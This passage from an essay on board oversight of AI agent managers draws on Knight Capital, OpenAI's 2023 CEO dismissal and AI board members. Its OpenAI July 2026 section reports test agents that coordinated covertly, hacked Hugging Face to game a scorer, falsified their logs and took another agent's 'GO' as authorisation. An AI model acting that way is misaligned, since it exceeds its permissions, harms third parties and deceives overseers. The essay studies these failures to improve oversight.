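A board's vote has advantages over the signatures at Cigna. Directors vote on far fewer decisions, and each involves far more money. Suppose a bad acquisition would cost a company $5 million and a proper review costs $20,000. If reviewers catch 80% of bad deals, the review pays for itself even if only one proposal in 200 is bad. The company also bears the loss from a bad deal, so unlike Cigna it has a financial reason to catch errors.

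Directors also have more power than Cigna's doctors did. The doctors worked for the company that wanted the denials, and nothing suggests they could change the list. A board can postpone a vote, hire its own expert, change the limits on an agent's authority or replace the agent. Directors also owe legal duties to the company, but courts tolerate weak oversight, so the threat of liability is limited.

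Directors also discuss proposals with one another, which may help. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025 on an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. The ChatGPT group also became more overconfident and made worse predictions. One share price is a narrow test, and a more cautious group will do better whenever the price is lower than expected. Still, the result suggests that a board should discuss an agent's proposal before its members consult an AI system about it individually.

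Group discussion can also discourage dissent. A director who repeatedly delays decisions that colleagues want to approve may lose influence or a future board seat, much as a slow doctor fell behind on the scorecard. Directors already face this pressure, and an agent manager's long record of good proposals would make each objection look less reasonable.

Many boards have their own version of batch signing, the consent agenda, which groups routine items so directors can approve them all in one vote without discussion. Any director can usually ask to remove an item and debate it. This works well for minutes and minor appointments, but management typically prepares the agenda. If an agent manager decided which of its proposals were routine, it could put 50 contracts into a single vote, and directors would have to read all 50 to know which to remove.

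## Knight Capital and the OpenAI agents of July 2026: losing control between meetings

Cigna's doctors at least had the claims in front of them before they signed, but an automated system can do great damage before anyone asks for a signature. The average S&P 500 board meets about every 51 days. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took nine days to find out. Neither case involved an agent manager, but in both the people in charge had the authority to stop the system and did not use it in time.

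### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its SMARS system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight's technicians began installing new code on the system's eight servers to prepare for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on 1 August. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, a technician missed one server (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Nobody noticed, because Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

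The eighth server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new program reused a switch that had once turned it on. The old code had stopped sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested, but Knight accidentally disabled that feature in 2005 and never retested it. When the server received 212 small customer orders on 1 August, it kept trading after they had been filled.

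It made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. News reports often put the loss at $440 million, which was Knight's first estimate.

These trades came at an average of about 1,500 a second, too fast for anyone to review, but Knight's staff had an earlier chance to prevent them. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named SMARS and described the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the people who received them generally did not read them. Staff had 89 minutes between the first e-mail and the market opening, about twice as long as the faulty trading lasted.

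Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that Knight had limited to $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too. Disconnecting the system would have been safer and would not have required anyone to understand the fault.

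### Limits that block an order before it leaves

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 to guard against this kind of danger. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls designed to block orders before they reach the market if the orders would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit, look like duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. With a narrow exception, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so that customers cannot loosen them. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

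Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, reaching $6.65 billion. If the $2 million limit had blocked orders automatically, it would have taken effect within the first second. Even a limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have stopped the trading after about 40 seconds. If a person had needed five minutes to notice the problem and disconnect the system, the positions would have reached about $740 million.

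The faster a system runs, the more it can do before a person can react. A preset limit allows the same total at any speed, because people choose the number in advance. Directors could take a whole meeting to decide how much an agent manager may spend in a day, and payment software could then enforce that limit in a fraction of a second. This makes preset limits one of the few controls that a part-time board can exercise over a very fast agent.

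But a limit has to measure the right quantity in the right place. Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS but did not compare them with the orders that came out. It capped the price of most orders but not the number of orders. Some of its trading groups had limits on their positions, but these did not count orders that SMARS had sent and the market had not yet filled. No automatic limit covered the firm as a whole. Skyfall's $30 limit on refunds has a similar gap.

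Limits can also be too tight. A limit that blocked every large order would have prevented the disaster but would have ruined Knight's business, so it would have a low J, the measure used earlier for board votes. And no spending limit can stop a bad contract that costs very little to sign.

Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certificate in March 2012, five months before the loss. Because of a drafting error that he did not notice, it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. All of them believed that Knight was following the rule, because reviews had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody had asked what would happen if SMARS itself failed. The chief executive's signature was therefore weak evidence about the controls,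 much like a Cigna doctor's signature on a claim.

Knight had also missed a warning of its own. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but did not ask whether another could flood the market with bad orders.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first it had brought under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The payment was less than 3% of what Knight lost on the faulty trading, so the threat of a fine added little to Knight's existing financial incentive to be careful.

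### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The agents in the second case were being tested and had no authority over any part of OpenAI's business. The company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and for the test it had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The case is still relevant to boards because specialists lost track of the agents for days, even though they were far closer to them than any director would be.

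OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. METR, which evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Between 8 and 13 July the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or about nine a minute, day and night. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat.

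OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | An alert led staff to the test, but they advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service | Staff found that agents had administrator access, repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
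| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 16–17 July | Continued to operate | After Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained further access inside OpenAI | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and then the public |

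Only two weeks passed between the restart of the tests and the public announcement, so a board could have met just before and just after without discussing any of it. But speed explains less of what went wrong at OpenAI than at Knight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen an agent using one in May. Bad news did not reach all the OpenAI managers who needed it, whereas at Blue Bell it had reached managers but not the board.

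OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this software was not running during the tests, even though they measured some of the company's models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but the company improved the software using what it learned from this incident, so the next incident may be harder to spot.

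### Records nobody could read in time

The agents left an enormous activity log, and the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and how they had reasoned. The investigation was too short for them to read every transcript, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A director with a few hours before a meeting would have to depend even more on someone else's summary.

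Some agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitoring systems read. A company with agent managers would also need to protect its logs from tampering by those agents.

The messages also show how an agent can acquire authority that nobody gave it. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. Some of the OpenAI agents refused to take part. The agents in Anthropic's shop had accepted forged board papers in much the same way, but there a person had set out to deceive them.

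The goal OpenAI set contributed to the problem. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Directors could create similar pressure by giving an agent manager a profit target that it cannot reach honestly. OpenAI now plans to reward its models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. A board could similarly make clear that an agent may report a target as unreachable, and not replace it merely for doing so.

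### Stopping unless someone can explain

On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

A half-hour wait would probably have been short enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. It would have been far too long at Knight, whose unwanted positions would have passed $4 billion by then. A board that adopts such a rule therefore has to set the wait according to how quickly each system can do harm, and for payments or trades it may have to be zero.

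The rule will interrupt some harmless work. In a hypothetical example, 98 of 100 severe alerts are false, and staff can clear 90 of the false ones within half an hour. They would then pause eight harmless tests to stop two dangerous ones. Most companies would accept that trade-off, but the example depends on staff never clearing a real alert by mistake. In June, staff correctly traced the alert to a test and let the test continue, even though knowing the source of the alert did not show that it was harmless.

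### What OpenAI's safety committee did

OpenAI's board committee for such matters, the Safety and Security Committee, belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that formally controls the business. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days. Fortune (2025) reports that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but only observes meetings of the for-profit company's board. He is also entitled to the AI safety information that the for-profit board receives.

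The committee can require OpenAI to reduce risks and can halt a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's structure. The group cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee formally requested a delay twice and many other times asked for more information before a final review. This is some evidence that the committee's control over releases is more than nominal, though the group considers the evidence limited.

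The committee's part in the July incident is less clear. In a post dated 21 July, which it later updated, OpenAI (2026) said its review of the incident was under the committee's oversight. It later added that the committee would receive the completed review. The technical report mentions the committee once, to describe its general role, and attributes no decision to it. OpenAI also paused some training in August to improve security, but it does not credit the committee with that choice in its summary of the incident. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the directors changed anything or only received reports.

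The committee could have prevented the intrusion by using its power to require safeguards, but only if the directors had known that OpenAI was running dangerous tests without its usual monitoring. Its power over releases could not have helped, because the main model was not awaiting release. A board in this position could extend its reserved powers to the conditions for such tests, and decide in advance that no high-risk test may start unless the monitoring is on and a named person can stop it. The board would then not vote on each test.

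The committee could also have commissioned an outside investigation with a wider scope. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, which directors would most need to judge. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that, when editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

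### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asked more of boards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking, and to give an internal team the power to check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also check the controls. An independent board committee would receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

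*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. The accord's text suggests that governments may eventually turn these steps into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump also signed an order that day telling the government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The definition could affect other companies if a later law uses it to decide who must comply.

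The accord's most useful promise is that directors will hear from an outside auditor as well as the company's own staff. Boeing's directors had no such source on safety. But if each company chooses its auditor and sets the audit's scope, management could still keep the most important questions out. OpenAI had a board committee, an internal safety group and security monitoring before July, so adopting the accord's structure would not by itself have prevented the intrusion. None of the reported commitments specifies how quickly a company must stop a dangerous system or who must be able to stop it.

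The market access rule is more demanding because it is legally binding and requires controls that act before an order leaves the firm. Yet Knight violated it for more than a year, and the SEC penalised the firm only after the loss. A committee set up under the accord could ask the auditor to trigger a realistic alarm without warning and measure how long the staff take to stop the system. At Knight, such a drill before August 2012 might have shown that nobody had instructions for disconnecting SMARS.

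## OpenAI's board in November 2023: a power to dismiss that did not hold

The people supervising Knight's trading system and OpenAI's test agents had the authority to stop them but used it too late. In November 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's directors used a board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days they had agreed to take him back. OpenAI's managers were all human, and nobody showed that the dismissal was unlawful. It failed because too many people would not work for the company without him.

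### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and restructured in 2019 to raise money from investors. OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit's board the "overall governing body" for everything OpenAI did. The board's independent directors held no shares in the business. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so investors could not vote the directors out.

Three of the board's six members worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to his testimony in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He considered it impossible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote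 a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear".

On Friday 17 November the board announced Altman's dismissal, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman lost his place as chairman and quit.

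OpenAI's executives then told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. The directors also briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but practical obstacles ended the talks.

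On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that day Microsoft, which had promised to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, said it would put the two dismissed men, Altman and Brockman, in charge of an AI research group of its own. On Monday 700 employees, most of OpenAI's staff, threatened in a letter to leave, according to Fortune (2023). Sutskever signed the letter too. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Sutskever's explanation that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

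The board decided on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former American treasury secretary, became the third member. OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors.

Microsoft's influence on the board may have gone beyond its observer seat. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two of them, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Although he described Microsoft's input as suggestions, the company had wanted Altman back and had helped to consider who would supervise him.

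### What the directors said they were not told

Toner gave her fullest early account in a 2024 podcast, where she said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied to the board (Fortune, 2024). Her best-known example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said the directors had no advance notice and learned of it on Twitter.

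Toner repeated this under oath in 2026, in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, she testified that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of notice. Musk's lawyers also represented Zilis, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's.

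OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and managers may not have expected it to become so popular. But a board that hears only what managers consider important will miss whatever those managers underestimate, as Boeing's directors did.

Toner also said that Altman had not been fully candid about his interest in an OpenAI investment fund (Field and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley testified that employees had copied Altman's behaviour and created a "culture of lying". Altman disputed these accounts, testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Taylor, who has chaired the board since Altman's return, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors.

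The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board had accurately stated its reasons and acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concern about product safety, finances or statements to investors.

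These findings are compatible, because a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive even when it does not have to. But OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers weighed particular accusations. Taylor and Summers, the directors who commissioned the review, had also joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

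At the trial, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports. No court therefore decided whether Altman had misled the board.

### A case built on one executive's evidence

Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He testified that he had fully believed her and had not checked her claims with several of the people they concerned, because it "didn't occur to me". He knew of no effort by the other directors to interview those people. He now sees second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

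Toner confirmed that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side, and that the directors did not consult Microsoft or other investors. The board went through two interim chief executives in less than a week, and neither firmly supported it. Murati, the first, wanted Altman back, although the directors had used her evidence. She testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted". Shear, the second, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

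A fuller inquiry would have helped the directors defend their decision, but it would also have warned Altman, and Sutskever thought a warning would end the attempt. Secrecy let them hold the vote but left them with little to show the staff afterwards. An independent investigator with direct access to company records might have reduced this problem, since the directors would not have needed Murati for evidence.

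### Why the dismissal failed

When Altman returned to OpenAI, he told employees that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". But the company could not run without the hundreds of people who were prepared to follow him. A board can use its power to dismiss only if the company can run without both the person it removes and everyone who would follow.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable, because it gave Altman somewhere to rebuild his team. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". Without the offer, some of the 700 might still have left, but they would have had to find new jobs or start a company.

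Overruling the chief executive in *Grimes v. Donald* would have cost an estimated $20 million, whereas OpenAI's directors risked losing nearly the whole business. Toner may have been willing to accept that loss, but Sutskever was not.

The employees may have been right to want Altman back, but few of them could have known whether the accusations were true, because the directors had not shown them the memo. They would probably have made the same threat whether or not the dismissal was justified. An override right that fails equally often in both cases scores close to zero on J, the measure used earlier for board votes.

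The directors' action had some effect. Altman was off the board for more than three months, and the new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. But the old board did not get the new chief executive it had wanted.

### Replacing a manager that cannot resign

An AI agent has no career to protect, and if directors want to replace it as manager, it cannot quit in protest, take a job at Microsoft or ask the staff to sign a letter. The directors could also test its successor on past decisions before making the change, which OpenAI's directors could not do with Shear. Agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests did organise themselves without permission, but a company can cut off an agent's access, which it cannot do with a person's friendships.

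People may still oppose an agent's removal. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days, after many of them complained. Employees who rely on an agent manager every day might object just as strongly, especially if its replacement makes their work harder.

A more serious obstacle is that there may be nobody left to take over. Murati knew OpenAI well enough to run it from the day Altman left. A company that an agent has managed for years may have dismissed the people who could run it, and those who remain may be out of practice. Suppose a company loses $2 million each week it has no working management, and an agent acting badly would do $100 million of harm unless the directors stopped it.

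| | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who could help run the company | 40 | 3 |
| Weeks needed to take over from the agent | 2 | 26 |
| Cost of stopping the agent | $4 million | $52 million |
| Chance of bad conduct that justifies stopping it | Over 4% | Over 52% |

The last row divides the cost of stopping the agent by the harm that stopping it would prevent. If directors think there is a 30% chance that the agent is acting badly, they should stop it in the first year but leave it running in the fourth, even though their legal powers and the evidence are the same in both years. By the fourth year, they would need to think it more likely than not that the agent is acting badly, and a board that depends on the agent's own reports may rarely be that sure. Keeping fallback managers and rehearsing a shutdown would lower the cost of stopping the agent, but the company would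 pay for both every year and might never need them.

The company may also buy all its agents from one supplier. If the same model serves as chief executive, finance chief and head of sales, replacing only the chief executive leaves any shared fault in the other two. A new agent from the same supplier may also have that fault, much as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's blind spots. Changing supplier would mean replacing the whole management at once.

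A supplier can gain a position like Microsoft's. Nadella said during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He explained at the trial that he meant the computing power OpenAI ran on, the software interface to its models and the products built on top. He was reassuring people that Microsoft's services would survive if OpenAI disappeared. A company that gets its agents, data and computing from one supplier would be in a weaker position, because it might not survive without that supplier.

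Investors may also punish a board for suspending its agent. If the share price falls 10% that day, the directors have to explain a visible loss, while the harm they prevented remains hypothetical. OpenAI's independent directors gave way even though they held no shares and answered to no shareholders, and directors of an ordinary listed company would have more reason to do so. Investors do sometimes gain from an interruption, as Knight's would have if someone had disconnected its trading system at once, but they may recognise this only afterwards.

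### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. It argues that people influence institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so an institution that neglects people's interests tends to work less well. If AI does more of this work, institutions will need people less, and people will have less influence over them.

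Competition makes this hard to resist, because a company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply may lose to one that doesn't. The losses can also reinforce each other. A government that collects less of its revenue from wages has less reason to listen to workers, and may listen more to the companies that replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over the future, even without a hostile AI or a single technical breakthrough.

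OpenAI's employees had the kind of influence the argument describes. They had no vote on the chief executive but prevailed because the company needed them. The board of a company run by agents would not face such a revolt, but it would also lose employees who might refuse a harmful order from management or the board, and insiders who might, as Murati did, show directors what the chief executive had not shown them.

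*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a serious weakness if the advance is likely to be uneven. A disaster or a political backlash could halt it and give people a chance to take back control while they still know how to run things. Within a company, though, such a chance is useful only if it comes early. In the example above, 40 people would be ready to help if a crisis came in the first year, but only three if it came in the fourth.

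Ownership gives another reason to doubt that influence depends on being needed. A company does not need a retired shareholder's work, but it must still count her vote and pay any dividend it declares on her shares, because courts enforce her rights. Courts could uphold directors' authority over an agent manager in the same way. But if the directors have nobody who can take over running the company, they may win the case and still have to leave the agent in charge.

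## AI advisers in the boardroom: from Abu Dhabi to Kazakhstan

OpenAI's directors built their case against Altman on evidence from one of his own executives, because they had no independent source of information about the company. A board-side AI adviser, which works for the directors and not for management, could be such a source. Companies have announced AI board members since 2014, but there is little evidence that any has changed a decision. The only one reported to vote at a national fund may not be independent of management.

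### VITAL and Aiden Insight

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) describes this as the first official announcement of its kind. Aging Analytics, a British research firm, had built VITAL to assess biotechnology companies using data such as their clinical trials, patents and earlier funding. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) reports that VITAL weighed more than 50 risk factors, helped the firm avoid financial collapse and earned voting rights.

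VITAL was not legally a director. Nikkei Asia reported in 2017 that the human directors treated it as an observer but had agreed not to make any investment it didn't support. This agreement gave VITAL a veto, which on paper is stronger than one vote among several. The rescue story is harder to assess, because nobody knows what the directors would have bought without VITAL.

International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, was more careful about legal status when it introduced Aiden Insight in February 2024. Aiden is a non-voting observer, so it has neither a director's powers nor a director's duties. Microsoft and the technology group G42 reportedly built it. The company said Aiden would analyse data continuously, assess risks and monitor compliance, but it does not appear to have published an example of a decision that Aiden changed.

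### SKAI's votes in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further in October 2025. Its *First in the Region* (2025) presents SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as an independent digital director with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents from the fund's history.

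Three months later Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's head of digitalisation, told a government briefing that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items. He said it gave an opinion on every item and voted for practically all of them, "like the other members of the board" (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в «Самрук-Казына»*, 2026, in Russian).

These votes don't reveal SKAI's J, the measure used earlier for board votes, because a program that approved everything would have nearly the same record. SKAI's opinions may still have been useful if they led managers to correct a paper before the meeting. The fund could show this by publishing the original and corrected versions of one such paper.

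Kazakhstan's financial regulator does not accept that SKAI can be a director. In a reply to an association of minority shareholders, which the Russian news agency TASS reported in January 2026, it pointed out that the law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons on a board. The rule applies to every such company, whoever owns it. The fund had relied on its own special law, under which its sole shareholder elects the board. But Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* notes that nothing in the special law overrides the general rule. Since the human directors voted the same way as SKAI, excluding its votes would probably not change any decision.

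SKAI's independence is also doubtful. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* reports that the fund's management is building a company-wide AI system also called SKAI. According to the Kazakh news site Profit.kz, assistants for finance, procurement, investment and four other areas will merge into a single SKAI assistant, and the fund expects AI to play a part in 70% of management decisions within two years. The fund has not made clear how separate the board member is from this system, and if they are the same, the software that helps managers prepare a proposal will also vote on it.

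SKAI remains on the board as a pilot, according to a company filing cited in *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). Its future is uncertain. In December 2026 the fund got a new head, Zhenis Kassymbek, and President Tokayev called for major reform (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*).

### Six human boards and one AI board

An experiment provides better evidence of what AI could add. Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School gave the same business case and agenda to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots. According to INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the AI board was a simulation in which several AI agents followed normal board procedure and shared a structured memory.

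Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, describes the scoring. The meeting lasted two hours, and the researchers kept a transcript. Independent experts and AI assessors then rated each board on eight criteria:

- decision quality
- how practical the decisions were
- collective learning
- participation
- use of facts
- fairness of the process
- depth of discussion
- the chair's performance

The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything. Assessors complained that the human boards "hesitated and circled around options" and had not engaged much with the board papers. The AI board cited figures from the papers and reconciled discrepancies between them during the meeting. The AI board did worse on the informal and interpersonal parts of a board's work.

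The experiment had only one AI board. If AI boards were no better than human ones, so that each of the seven boards was equally likely to come first, the AI board would still have had a one-in-seven chance of winning. Its win on several criteria is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same assessors were rating the same meeting. Neither Stern nor INSEAD's summary gives the size of the gap in scores. Running the AI board another twenty times on different cases would be a cheap way to test whether the result holds.

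The assessors also judged only the discussion, not what happened afterwards. A plan with clear targets and next steps can still be bad, and AI assessors may favour the kind of text AI produces. For a board supervising an agent manager, the larger limitation is that nobody in the exercise was trying to hide anything. The AI board's skill at reconciling figures is promising, but the experiment did not test whether it would notice a missing figure.

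Christian Stadler and Martin Reeves ran a year-long trial of AI in real executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian company. They conclude in *When AI Gets a Board Seat* that AI is valuable to a team because it differs from people. Bana and Julka report that AI helped most by interrupting fixed ways of thinking and slowing decisions enough for reflection. But the trial involved managers making decisions together, not directors supervising managers.

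### How directors use AI now

Most directors use AI for simpler tasks. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm, IQ-EQ, administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that for now AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes. But a director at one company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI system to argue against every deal. Mark Freebairn, a headhunter, knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but he calls this very uncommon.

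Birchall reports that boards often use AI without a formal policy. There are few reliable counts of how many boards have one. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Of the directors, 49% said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make, which is not the same as having a policy. Many directors would also struggle to write a good policy. Prince, in *The AI-Enabled Board*, cites a figure from the head of Deloitte's AI institute that 79% of board members have limited or no knowledge of AI.

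### What an adviser could find

An adviser that only summarises the board pack will omit whatever the pack omits. It has to read the underlying records to act as a counterweight.

At Blue Bell, the ice cream company, an AI adviser could have collected the positive listeria tests from managers' records, searched the board's papers and minutes for mentions of them, and listed those that nobody had reported to the board. This would have needed little knowledge of food safety, because the laboratory had already marked the results as positive.

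Comparing board packs over time can reveal problems that no single pack shows. Bana and Julka suggest using AI to look for patterns and inconsistencies in old packs. Suppose six quarterly packs in a row each report another two-month delay to a factory's opening. Each delay sounds minor, but together they amount to a year. An AI adviser could also notice that a measure disappeared after a bad quarter, which a director with 220 pages to read could easily miss.

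The adviser can then draft a question about each finding, with a link to the record behind it. A question about four named test results is much harder to evade than "Are we comfortable with safety?", which invites reassurance. McEnteggart says that since starting to use AI, one director she has known for years asks questions they would never have asked before.

Management will have AI too, which may make managers less open with the board. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) explains why with a mathematical model of a human chief executive. The difficulty of each problem and the chief executive's knowledge are both random numbers between 0 and 1. The chief executive can solve the problem alone if knowledge at least equals difficulty, which happens half the time. Otherwise the board could help, but asking for help makes the chief executive look weak and raises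 the risk of dismissal.

AI gives private advice without that risk. If the chief executive cannot solve 50% of problems alone and AI can solve 40% of those, only 30% of all problems still need the board's help. In the model, shareholders then choose a friendlier board to keep the chief executive sharing information, and dismissals become rarer. Giving the board its own AI softens these effects but reverses them only if AI improves directors' skills much more than the chief executive's.

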